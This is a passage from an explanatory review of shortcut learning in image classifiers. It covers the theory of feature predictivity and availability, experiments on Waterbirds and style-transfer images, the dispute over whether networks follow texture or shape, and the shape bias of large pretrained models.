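Here μ_s and μ_c are the values of μ for the shortcut and the core feature. When both features have a predictivity of 90%, their weights are equal. If the shortcut's predictivity drops to 85% while the core feature's stays at 90%, the shortcut's weight is 0.27 and the core feature's is 0.66. At about 78%, the shortcut's weight falls to zero because it adds no information beyond what the core feature provides.

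A network with a positive bias therefore doesn't always follow the shortcut more often than the core feature. With an 85% shortcut, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network needs a bias above 0.67 for that to happen. One network that the researchers use as an illustration has a bias of 0.53, and a network with that bias would still follow the core feature slightly more often with an 85% shortcut.

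### What increases the bias

The standard network had eight layers and was trained on 3,200 examples, and the researchers averaged the results of ten runs. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the network relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it could also rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. The pattern was the same when the researchers changed the correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8.

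Nesting had a similar effect. When two features were equally amplified, networks favoured the one directly present in the input over the one that the researchers had passed through extra random layers.

The bias also depended on the network's depth and type of hidden unit. Deeper networks had a larger bias when an 85% shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. A linear unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, while a ReLU unit replaces negative sums with zero and a tanh unit squashes large sums towards 1 or −1. Networks with linear units showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce one.

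Hermann and colleagues then tested a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the shortcut and the square's colour was the core feature, so a preference for colour over shape could not favour either cue. They varied the shortcut's availability by enlarging the circle to as much as five times its base size of 400 pixels.

When the circle and square were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size, in line with Wolff and Wolff's result for such cues. When the circle was four times its base size, the network favoured it even when it was less predictive than the square. By the same logic, a large area of white plumage could outweigh a small but more reliable detail, such as the shape of the beak.

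### Why linear models are nearly unbiased

The linear two-input classifier in the previous section labelled a black swan "dog" when the colour signal was twice as strong as the shape signal, but the linear networks here had little bias even when the shortcut was 32 times as strong. The two results are compatible because the training data differ.

In the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues, the classes overlap. Some swans have features more typical of dogs, so no set of weights labels everything correctly, and one set fits best. Suppose the best score is

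0.27 × colour + 0.66 × shape

and someone multiplies every colour value by 64. Dividing the colour weight by 64 gives every picture the same score as before, and therefore the same loss. The best fit still labels every picture the same way.

Amplifying a feature can still change how quickly a linear model reaches its final solution. If a feature is 64 times as strong, its weight updates are 64 times as large and each unit of weight has 64 times as much effect on the score, so its influence at first grows about 64² = 4,096 times as fast. If training stops too early, even a linear model will rely on that feature too much.

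With white swans and black dogs, the classes don't overlap. Doubling any weights that label every training picture correctly doubles every margin, which lowers the cross-entropy loss on every picture. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite set of weights is best. Training approaches the max-margin solution, which depends on the scale of the inputs because a strong signal needs only a small weight.

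Hermann and colleagues used squared error, the squared difference between the score and the correct label, instead of cross-entropy. Unlike cross-entropy, squared error reaches its minimum at finite weights on the swan collection. Because colour and shape always agree in that collection, infinitely many combinations of weights reach the minimum, and gradient descent from zero again reaches the one that favours the stronger signal.

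### The neural tangent kernel

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse. Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, a measure of how much a training step on one picture changes the network's score for another:

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

Here ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the score for picture *x* would change if each weight increased slightly. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

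For the two-input classifier, ∇*f*(*x*) is the input itself. With a colour signal of 2, a white swan is (2, 1) and a black swan is (−2, 1), so *K* = 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3. A step that raises the white swan's score therefore lowers the black swan's, which is how this classifier ends up labelling a black swan as a dog.

*K* changes during training in an ordinary network but stays fixed in an infinitely wide one, so researchers can calculate what the infinitely wide network will learn. The calculation splits the network's output into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of scores that training fits independently. With squared error, the error in each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, *t* is the training time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern's eigenvalue is nine times another's, then when training has removed 99% of the error in the first pattern, it has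 removed only 40% of the error in the second.

Hermann and colleagues calculate how sensitive the learned function is to a slight rescaling of each feature. They call a network biased if it is more sensitive to one feature because of its amplification. They prove that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features. For a ReLU network, the direction of the bias is

sign[(*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)]

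where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the amplifications of the two features. A result of +1 means a bias towards the more available feature, and −1 means a bias towards the less available one. When the features are equally predictive, μ₁ = μ₂ and the result is always +1. Otherwise, the feature with the larger product *a*μ has more influence, so enough amplification can make up for lower predictivity.

For example, suppose the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and an amplification of 1. A shortcut with a predictivity of 80% would have the larger product if its amplification exceeded 1.28 / 0.84 ≈ 1.5. A shortcut with a predictivity of 60% would need an amplification above about 5.1.

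These numbers are only illustrative, because the proof relies on several approximations:

- The network has a single hidden layer and is infinitely wide.
- The spread of each class around its centre is close to zero.
- A quadratic curve, (815/3072)(1 + *u*)², replaces the exact curve in the ReLU kernel, where *u* measures how closely the directions of two inputs agree.

The researchers checked the last two approximations by fitting the exact ReLU kernel to 50 examples per simulation, and the results followed the same pattern. But the standard deviation was only 0.01, so the classes still hardly overlapped. With so little overlap, every feature predicts the label almost perfectly, and μ no longer corresponds to a predictivity of 80% or 90%.

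The theorem also gives only the direction of the bias. In the ReLU network, the two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, and for a 10% rescaling that ninth-order difference is less than a trillionth. The evidence that the bias is large enough to matter comes from the trained networks.

The theorem for linear networks is also narrower than it sounds. A linear kernel has only one eigenfunction in this approximation, so rescaling a feature changes only the size of the learned function, which the sensitivity measure ignores. But the function still gives each latent feature a weight of *a*²μ. If colour is twice as strong as shape and equally predictive, it gets four times the weight, and the network still labels a black swan as a dog.

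### Birds on the wrong background

Researchers can study predictivity and availability in more realistic pictures with Waterbirds, the dataset on which Puli and colleagues tested their loss functions. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto background scenes. In the usual training set, about 95% of the birds of each type, waterbirds and landbirds, appear on the matching background, water or land.

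Hermann and colleagues made their own versions, in which the bird's predictivity stayed at 99% while the background's varied. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 1,200 pictures and tested them on pictures in which the bird and background agreed or conflicted. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy rose when the two agreed and fell sharply when they conflicted. The optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less.

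A short calculation shows why the optimal classifier changes so little. Suppose the background is right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the bird's. When the two conflict, the bird is right in

0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 84%

of cases. The best choice is therefore to follow the bird, as it would be for any background that is right less than 99% of the time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, because the optimal classifier is given the type of bird directly, while a network has to learn from 1,200 pictures how to tell the two kinds apart. If it can identify the bird correctly in only 80% of them, relying on a background cue that is 95% reliable is reasonable. The experiment shows that the background is more available to the network, but not how much less an ideal learner trained on the same pictures would rely on it.

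To find out what makes the background available, the researchers changed the training pictures while keeping the bird's predictivity at 99%. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change and tested them on conflict images. Networks identified the bird more accurately if the researchers

- enlarged the bird, which also left less room for the background
- removed parts of the background around it
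- turned the background grey
- blurred the background or added noise to it.

Enlarging the bird changes both cues at once, so removing background is a cleaner way to test the effect of the background's size. The effect of greying suggests that the networks used the colour of the scenery, such as blue for water. Maps of which pixels affected the answer similarly showed that networks trained with small birds relied mainly on the background, while those trained with larger birds relied on the bird.

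The team ran a similar test on CelebA, where the core feature was whether people had labelled a face "attractive" and the other cue was smiling. The networks again relied on smiling more than its predictivity justified.

### Common shortcuts and scattered data

More recently, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) challenged the assumption that each class has almost no spread. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, they studied linear networks on data that form several groups, each with its own centre and spread. For example, the groups could be white swans, black dogs, and the rarer black swans and white dogs.

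They find that patterns associated with larger groups have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. If the centres of the groups lie at right angles to each other, the size of a group's influence on the fully trained network is

*w* = π*m* / (*V* + π*m*²)

where π is the group's share of the training pictures, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, and *V* is the average variance within the groups. The table applies this formula to a common group with 47.5% of the pictures and a rare group with 2.5%, both with *m* = 1.

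| Variance *V* | Influence of the common group | Influence of the rare group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.024 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without any spread, a rare group has as much influence as a common one. Lim and colleagues consider Hermann and colleagues' assumption risky because real pictures vary a great deal. They found the same pattern in a small ReLU network trained on four groups of points, where group size shifted the boundary between the classes only when the points were widely scattered.

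One analysis finds linear networks unbiased and the other finds that they learn shortcuts because Hermann and colleagues count only reliance on a cue beyond the statistical optimum, whereas Lim and colleagues count all of it. A linear network can fit its training data as well as any linear network could and still fail on black swans, because the training data contain so few of them.

This also limits how much it helps to control margins, the remedy that Puli and colleagues proposed. Lim and colleagues prove that a very strong spectral decoupling penalty gives a linear network the same relative weights as training with squared error. Squared error doesn't keep pushing margins higher, but larger groups still have more influence under it, so large margins are not the only cause of shortcuts.

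Their test of a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds gives a more detailed picture of how the cues combine:

| Bird | Background | Share labelled "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | water | 92.7% |
| Waterbird | land | 47.2% |
| Landbird | water | 24.0% |
| Landbird | land | 0.6% |

The network used the background, but not only the background, since it labelled most landbirds on water correctly. Its most common answer in each row matches the rule "waterbird only if both the bird and the background point to it". This rule has the same form as "swan only if both white and swan-shaped", which looked contrived in the first section.

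A ResNet-18 followed the other mixed rule on a set of pets in which 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. It usually answered "dog" if the animal either was a dog or had a light coat, so it gave that label to 94% of the dark dogs but also to 77% of the light-coloured cats. Lim and colleagues also found that a network trained from scratch relied on the shortcut, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the kind of animal.

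Lim and colleagues propose measuring availability in real pictures by how closely a set of labels matches the kernel's patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In a digit task where a small patch was the shortcut, a larger patch had higher availability. But the measure also rises when the shortcut agrees with the correct label more often, so it separates availability from predictivity less cleanly than amplification does.

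On Waterbirds, they compared the availability of the correct labels with that of a "shortcut label", which they set to the network's most common answer for each group. With cross-entropy training, the shortcut label's availability was 0.015 higher, but the margin of error was 0.045, so this is not evidence of a difference. With squared error, the gap was 0.018, with a margin of error of 0.008.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear networks and data in bell-shaped groups, and that their result about learning speed assumes an infinitely wide network. A group whose centre is far from zero has a larger eigenvalue but can have less influence after training, so a cue that the network learns quickly may not end up dominating.

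The measure of availability can also miss a shortcut. In one test, the researchers made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Most of the training birds were landbirds, so the network first learned to label every image "landbird". The background had lower availability than the correct labels throughout training, yet the network's final predictions followed the background more closely than the correct labels.

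## Do networks trained on ordinary photographs follow texture or shape?

When an image's texture and shape suggest different labels, convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training mostly follow texture, while people mostly follow shape. Researchers still disagree about whether these networks also depend more on texture when they recognise ordinary photographs, and the answer changes with the method used to remove each cue.

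In most of the experiments so far, researchers arranged the cues in the training pictures. Nobody did this for ImageNet's photographs, so networks trained on them are a better guide to what happens in practice. A photograph of a black swan won't work as a test, because "black swan" is one of ImageNet's thousand labels and the networks have already learned it. So researchers make conflict images, and in most of these the shape matches one label and the texture another. A texture is a pattern with roughly the same statistics throughout a region, such as fur, feathers or a wall of identical bottles.

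### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The debate began with an experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Convolutional networks were already known to label photographs correctly even when the overall shape had been scrambled, and to do badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture. These findings didn't fit what many researchers assumed at the time, that the networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

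The researchers made their conflict images with style transfer, which gives one picture the surface of another:

1. A trained network processes a photograph of a cat, and the method stores the activations from one of the higher layers. These depend on what is where in the picture.
2. The network processes a close-up of elephant skin. This time the method stores how strongly pairs of filters respond together, averaged over all positions. Averaging discards the layout and keeps the texture.
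3. The method adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its activations resemble the cat's and its filter pairs resemble those of the elephant skin.

The images covered 16 categories: five kinds of animal (cats, dogs, bears, elephants and birds), five vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and aeroplanes) and six household objects (knives, bottles, ovens, chairs, clocks and keyboards). The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, and used only pictures that all four of their test networks labelled correctly. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture (16 × 16), or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, which leaves 1,200 images with conflicting cues.

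The four networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, all convolutional and trained on ImageNet. The researchers mapped the networks' thousand labels onto the 16 categories. Ten people also saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

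| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The ratio excludes the many answers that matched neither cue. For a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, "indri" (a kind of lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%.

Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference in much deeper networks, in a heavily compressed one, and in one trained on a different photograph collection. People still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. The networks' texture bias was weaker when the researchers cut textures into the outline of an object and put them on a white background, so part of the effect may depend on how the conflict images were made.

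### Small patches are almost enough for ImageNet

One reason for a network to rely on texture is that texture helps it label photographs correctly. Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that classify a photograph from small square patches and ignore how the patches fit together. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct label was among the network's five top-ranked labels.

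| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to show the outline of most objects, labelled 70% of ordinary photographs correctly.

For the right-hand column, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. They then trained and tested the networks on these images. The BagNets did much worse, as one would expect if they had relied on texture.

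A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after training on ordinary photographs, so the same architecture can learn either preference. Without further training, this network also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it had started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, which weakens the result as evidence of transfer. A network trained on ordinary photographs got only 16.4% on stylised ones.

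But after stylised training, the network's first guess was right for 60.2% of ordinary photographs, down from 76.1%. Training on both kinds of picture brought this back up to 74.6%, and further training on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues also argued that a preference for shape makes networks more robust to image damage such as noise and fog. Training on both ordinary photographs and stylised pictures lowered a standard error score for such damage from 76.7 to 69.3. But training on stylised pictures alone gave a score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's, despite producing a strong shape bias.

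In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested the argument by increasing shape bias in another way. They trained a ResNet-18 on edge maps (line drawings extracted from photographs) and then on the photographs as well. It labelled 155 of 400 conflict images by shape, compared with 144 for a network trained with stylised pictures and 63 for one trained only on photographs. Yet training on edge maps did not consistently improve robustness. The most robust network was trained on photographs blended with stylised edge maps, which strongly reduced its shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the variety of styles, and that shape bias is only a by-product.

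They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift its activations. This alone increased its shape bias considerably. The network had apparently already learned shape features but given them little weight.

### Cropping and colour changes shift the preference

Networks are rarely trained on stylised paintings. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for causes of texture bias in standard training. They first checked whether convolutional networks find shape hard to learn.

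Hermann and colleagues used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of small S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small ones as the texture. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training. So the architecture doesn't prevent networks from learning shape, and they next examined the training pictures.

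Engineers usually alter photographs at random during training, a practice called data augmentation. One standard alteration is to crop each photograph to a random rectangle, which may cover as little as 8% of its area. A small crop from a picture of a swan might contain only feathers and still be labelled "swan". Cropping therefore removes the outline from many training examples but leaves the texture. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%.

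They then distorted the colours of randomly chosen training photographs, blurred them and added noise, which makes texture a less reliable cue. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
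| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent changes | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network followed shape more often than texture, although it had never seen a painting. The columns of answers are more informative than the shape-bias ratio, which could have risen just because the network became worse at recognising textures. The share of shape answers more than tripled. But the network also became 5.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs.

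Changing the architecture had much less effect. A version of ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original. Changing the training task had a moderate effect. A ResNet-50 that learned its features by predicting how far photographs had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one that learned them from labels.

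Hermann and colleagues also took networks trained on centre crops and trained decoders to identify shape and texture from their activations on the conflict images. With 16 categories, guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a decoder identified the shape in 77.9% of the images and the texture in 65.6%, even though AlexNet itself classified the images more often by texture. For ResNet-50 the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to decode in the final layers of both networks, so some shape information is lost just before the network produces a label.

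### Why texture can win in photographs but not in drawings

Photographs differ from the drawn pictures that Hermann and Lampinen used in ways that favour texture. This may explain why the results above seem to contradict their finding that shape was easier to decode than texture after training on pictures in which both predicted the label.

Each drawing contained one complete shape, which varied only in position and rotation. In photographs, an animal's outline changes with pose and camera angle, other objects may hide part of it, and random cropping often cuts it off. Fur and feathers look much the same in every pose and appear in almost any crop of the animal, so in Wolff and Wolff's terms, texture has a strong signal and little noise.

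Shape and texture were also equally predictive in the drawings, which is not true of ImageNet. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and some have nearly the same shape but different coats. A network that ignored texture would confuse them. Hermann and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of texture bias, but their experiments don't isolate it. The evidence for cropping is more direct, because they changed the cropping and measured the result.

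Measured shape bias also depends on the test images. Style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture gets far more evidence for the elephant texture than for the cat shape. When Wolff and Wolff masked the background, ResNet-50's shape bias rose sharply.

### Texture in unaltered photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried to measure the influence of texture without making conflict images. They showed a trained network pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which object labels it gave them. Striped pictures, for example, might often get the label "zebra". They then compared the network's output for an ordinary photograph with its typical output for each texture, and took the closest match as the texture in the photograph.

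Hoak and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet's test photographs differed by up to 66% between pictures with the usual texture for their class and pictures with other textures. They also examined a collection of unaltered photographs that networks confidently mislabel, and more than 90% of these had a texture that was unusual for their true class.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the method uses the network's own output to determine a photograph's texture. If a network labels a photograph of a beetle "honeycomb" for a reason unrelated to texture, its output will still resemble its output for honeycomb patterns, so the photograph will be classified as having a honeycomb texture. Mislabelled photographs will therefore tend to be classified as having the "wrong" texture, whatever caused the mistake.

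The researchers checked the method against human judgement. Ten graduate students chose the best of four textures for each photograph and agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. So the method picks up real textures, but not reliably enough to support a figure like 90%.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the conclusion drawn from the conflict images. They object that:

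- style transfer copies colours and small pieces of outline along with the texture, so a "texture" answer may have another cause
- the texture fills the background as well as the object
- people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

They also object, as mentioned earlier, that the cue that wins a conflict need not be the one that ordinary recognition depends on.

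For example, the small network from earlier, with its "swan" lead of 3 × colour + 0.5 × shape, always followed colour when the cues disagreed. Removing the colour from its pictures sets the colour input to zero, but a swan still gets a lead of 0.5 and a dog −0.5, so every answer is correct. Every answer is also correct if the shape is removed instead. The network can therefore do without either cue in a removal test, even though colour dominates in a conflict test.

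Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, such as the outline of a whole animal, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as a beak or an ear. They smoothed out texture with a filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from category names instead of icons.

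The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
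| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

The test is a useful addition, but it doesn't establish that shape matters more than texture. The researchers found that a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Removing more of a cue usually lowers accuracy more.

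The 6 × 6 shuffle may also affect more than shape. Each square is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33 × 33 pixel patches fit inside a single square. The shuffle would therefore break most of the patches used by a BagNet with that patch size, even though the network ignores how patches fit together. The lost information could be called local shape or coarse texture, depending partly on how those terms are defined.

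Networks and people still differed clearly. Smoothing the texture reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 with basic training by about a fifth and people's accuracy by about a fiftieth.

Burgert and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained on other kinds of picture. Most networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs. One would expect this if networks learn whichever cues work for the task.

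### Matching the damage

A fair comparison has to remove similar amounts of useful information from shape and texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026) attempts this by measuring the damage to each on a common scale.

The method describes each picture by a fixed set of measurements that don't come from a neural network. From the undamaged pictures, it finds the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories. It then calculates the separability *J*, which is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by blurring or distorting the pictures is

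damage = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(original)

If blurring lowers *J* from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The researchers can then look for a strength of distortion that also causes damage of 0.25, and compare a network's accuracy under the blur and the distortion.

They used blur to remove texture and smooth warping to disrupt shape. When blur and warping damaged the pictures equally, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found. Vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both blur and warping.

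However, the researchers had also replaced the shuffled squares with warping, and that change, rather than matching the damage, may have reversed the result. In a preliminary test at fixed strengths, before any matching, four of the five convolutional networks already did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping.

Blur isn't a pure test of texture either, because it also softens outlines. In the same preliminary test, it reduced the two measures of shape to 79% and 57% of their original values. The common scale also depends on the chosen measurements, so two alterations that do equal damage by that scale may still remove different amounts of the information a network could have used. The paper limits its conclusion to the alterations, networks and measurements it tested.

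### What the ratio hides

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both the conflict images and the score.

One objection to the shape bias score is that it ignores how often a network labels images by either cue. If a network labels 8% of the images by shape and 2% by texture, its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. A network that labels 80% by shape and 20% by texture has the same shape bias, although it recognises ten times as many cues. Shape bias may also rise only because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

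The choice of labels can distort the score further. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first for an image with a cat's shape, followed by "cat" and "dog". If the test has no "rabbit" category, the network's answer counts as "cat", and it gets credit for recognising the shape even though it ranked "rabbit" higher.

The set of allowed labels makes a large difference on the original images. When Kim and colleagues restricted the labels, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet matched the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%, on average. With all the labels allowed, they matched the shape in only 4% and the texture in 21%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the answers that match either cue falls from 40% to 16%. Texture matches are therefore still more common with the full set of labels, and by a wider margin, but three quarters of the answers match neither cue.

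People also find the images difficult. When asked to name both the shape and the texture, they identified the shape in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. People may therefore favour shape partly because they can't recognise some of the textures.

Kim and colleagues replaced the images with 6,000 that each show one cue. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and appear as white contours on black. The other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs, and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. With all labels allowed, convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

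The new score measures sensitivity to each cue separately. For every image, it takes the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking and calculates one divided by that position. The sensitivity is the average:

sensitivity = (1 / *N*) × Σ 1 / *r*_*i*

where *N* is the number of images and *r*_*i* is the rank of the correct label for image *i*. If the correct label comes first, second and hundredth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.50. Shape preference is then shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities, but Kim and colleagues report the two sensitivities as well.

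By this measure, a ResNet-50 with standard training is almost neutral, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more sensitive to both cues tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs.

The new measure also gives a different result for adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny deliberate changes in the input. Adversarial training seemed to increase shape preference on the old images more than methods designed for that purpose, but on the new images it had no significant effect on preference and didn't make the networks more sensitive to either cue.

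Kim and colleagues treat this as a sign that their test is more reliable, because they had expected adversarial training to have no such effect. That is weak evidence, since a test can match researchers' expectations and still be wrong. A more basic limitation is that the new images contain no conflict between shape and texture. A network may recognise an hourglass from its contours and a strawberry from its surface, but this doesn't determine what it would call an hourglass with a strawberry's surface.

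### What remains of the texture claim

Several groups have confirmed the original observation that convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training classify style-transfer images by texture more often than by shape. This remains true when all the labels are allowed. The size of the bias is much less certain, since it depends on the background, the cropping during training and the list of allowed labels.

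The evidence does not support the broader claims about texture bias. A convolutional architecture that learns to prefer texture can also learn to prefer shape, so the bias is not built into convolution. Decoders can recover shape from the networks' activations, so the networks retain information about it. It is still unsettled whether ordinary recognition depends more on texture than on shape, because the two attempts to measure this by removing cues altered the images differently and reached opposite conclusions.

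For the black swan, conflict tests are more relevant than removal tests, because the question is which label the network chooses when the cues disagree. But style transfer copies colour along with texture, so the cat with elephant skin is also elephant grey, and the benchmark can't distinguish a network that follows the wrinkles from one that follows the grey. ResNet-50's small drop in accuracy on greyscale photographs doesn't settle this either, because a network may classify photographs well without colour and still follow colour when it conflicts with other cues.

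## Does a large pretrained model choose differently?

It depends on how people use the model. A model that has learned from captioned pictures of black swans can recognise one when asked directly. But engineers often build a new classifier from such a model. If they train that classifier only on white swans and black dogs, the colour rule and the shape rule both fit the training pictures again.

Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. It can change which cues the network extracts, and how strongly, before the network receives any pictures for that task.

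### When the model has already seen black swans

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, can classify pictures without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture's list becomes similar to that of its own caption. To classify an animal, CLIP compares its picture with "a photo of a swan" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closer match.

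If CLIP's captioned pictures include black swans and white dogs, all four kinds of picture in the swan problem have a label. The number of rules that fit the data then falls from 2² = 4 to 2⁰ = 1, leaving only the shape rule. A network could still memorise the rare black swans instead of learning this rule.

A black swan is therefore a poor test of such a model's inductive bias. A cat with elephant skin is a better test, because captions rarely describe anything like it. Researchers have tested many large models on the style-transfer images of Geirhos and colleagues and reported the results as shape bias, the disputed ratio that leaves out answers matching neither cue, so small differences between models mean little.

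### Most large models follow shape more often

ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Google researchers pretrained it on about 4 billion images, then trained it further on ImageNet. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87%, the highest of any vision model at the time.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, reported even higher figures for three image generators they had turned into classifiers. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured several versions of CLIP and many models that combine vision with language. The table compares some of these results with those for smaller networks and people, and every figure in it uses the disputed ratio.

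| Model | Pretraining pictures | Year of result | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2024 | 22% |
| ViT-L, a smaller vision transformer | ImageNet-21k, an extended ImageNet | 2023 | 42% |
| ViT-22B | about 4 billion images | 2023 | 87% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder | captioned pictures | 2024 | 21% |
| CLIP with a ViT-L image encoder | captioned pictures | 2024 | 60% |
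| Parti, an image generator | captioned pictures | 2023 | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | captioned pictures | 2023 | 93% |
| Imagen, an image generator | captioned pictures | 2023 | 99% |
| People | | 2018 | 96% |

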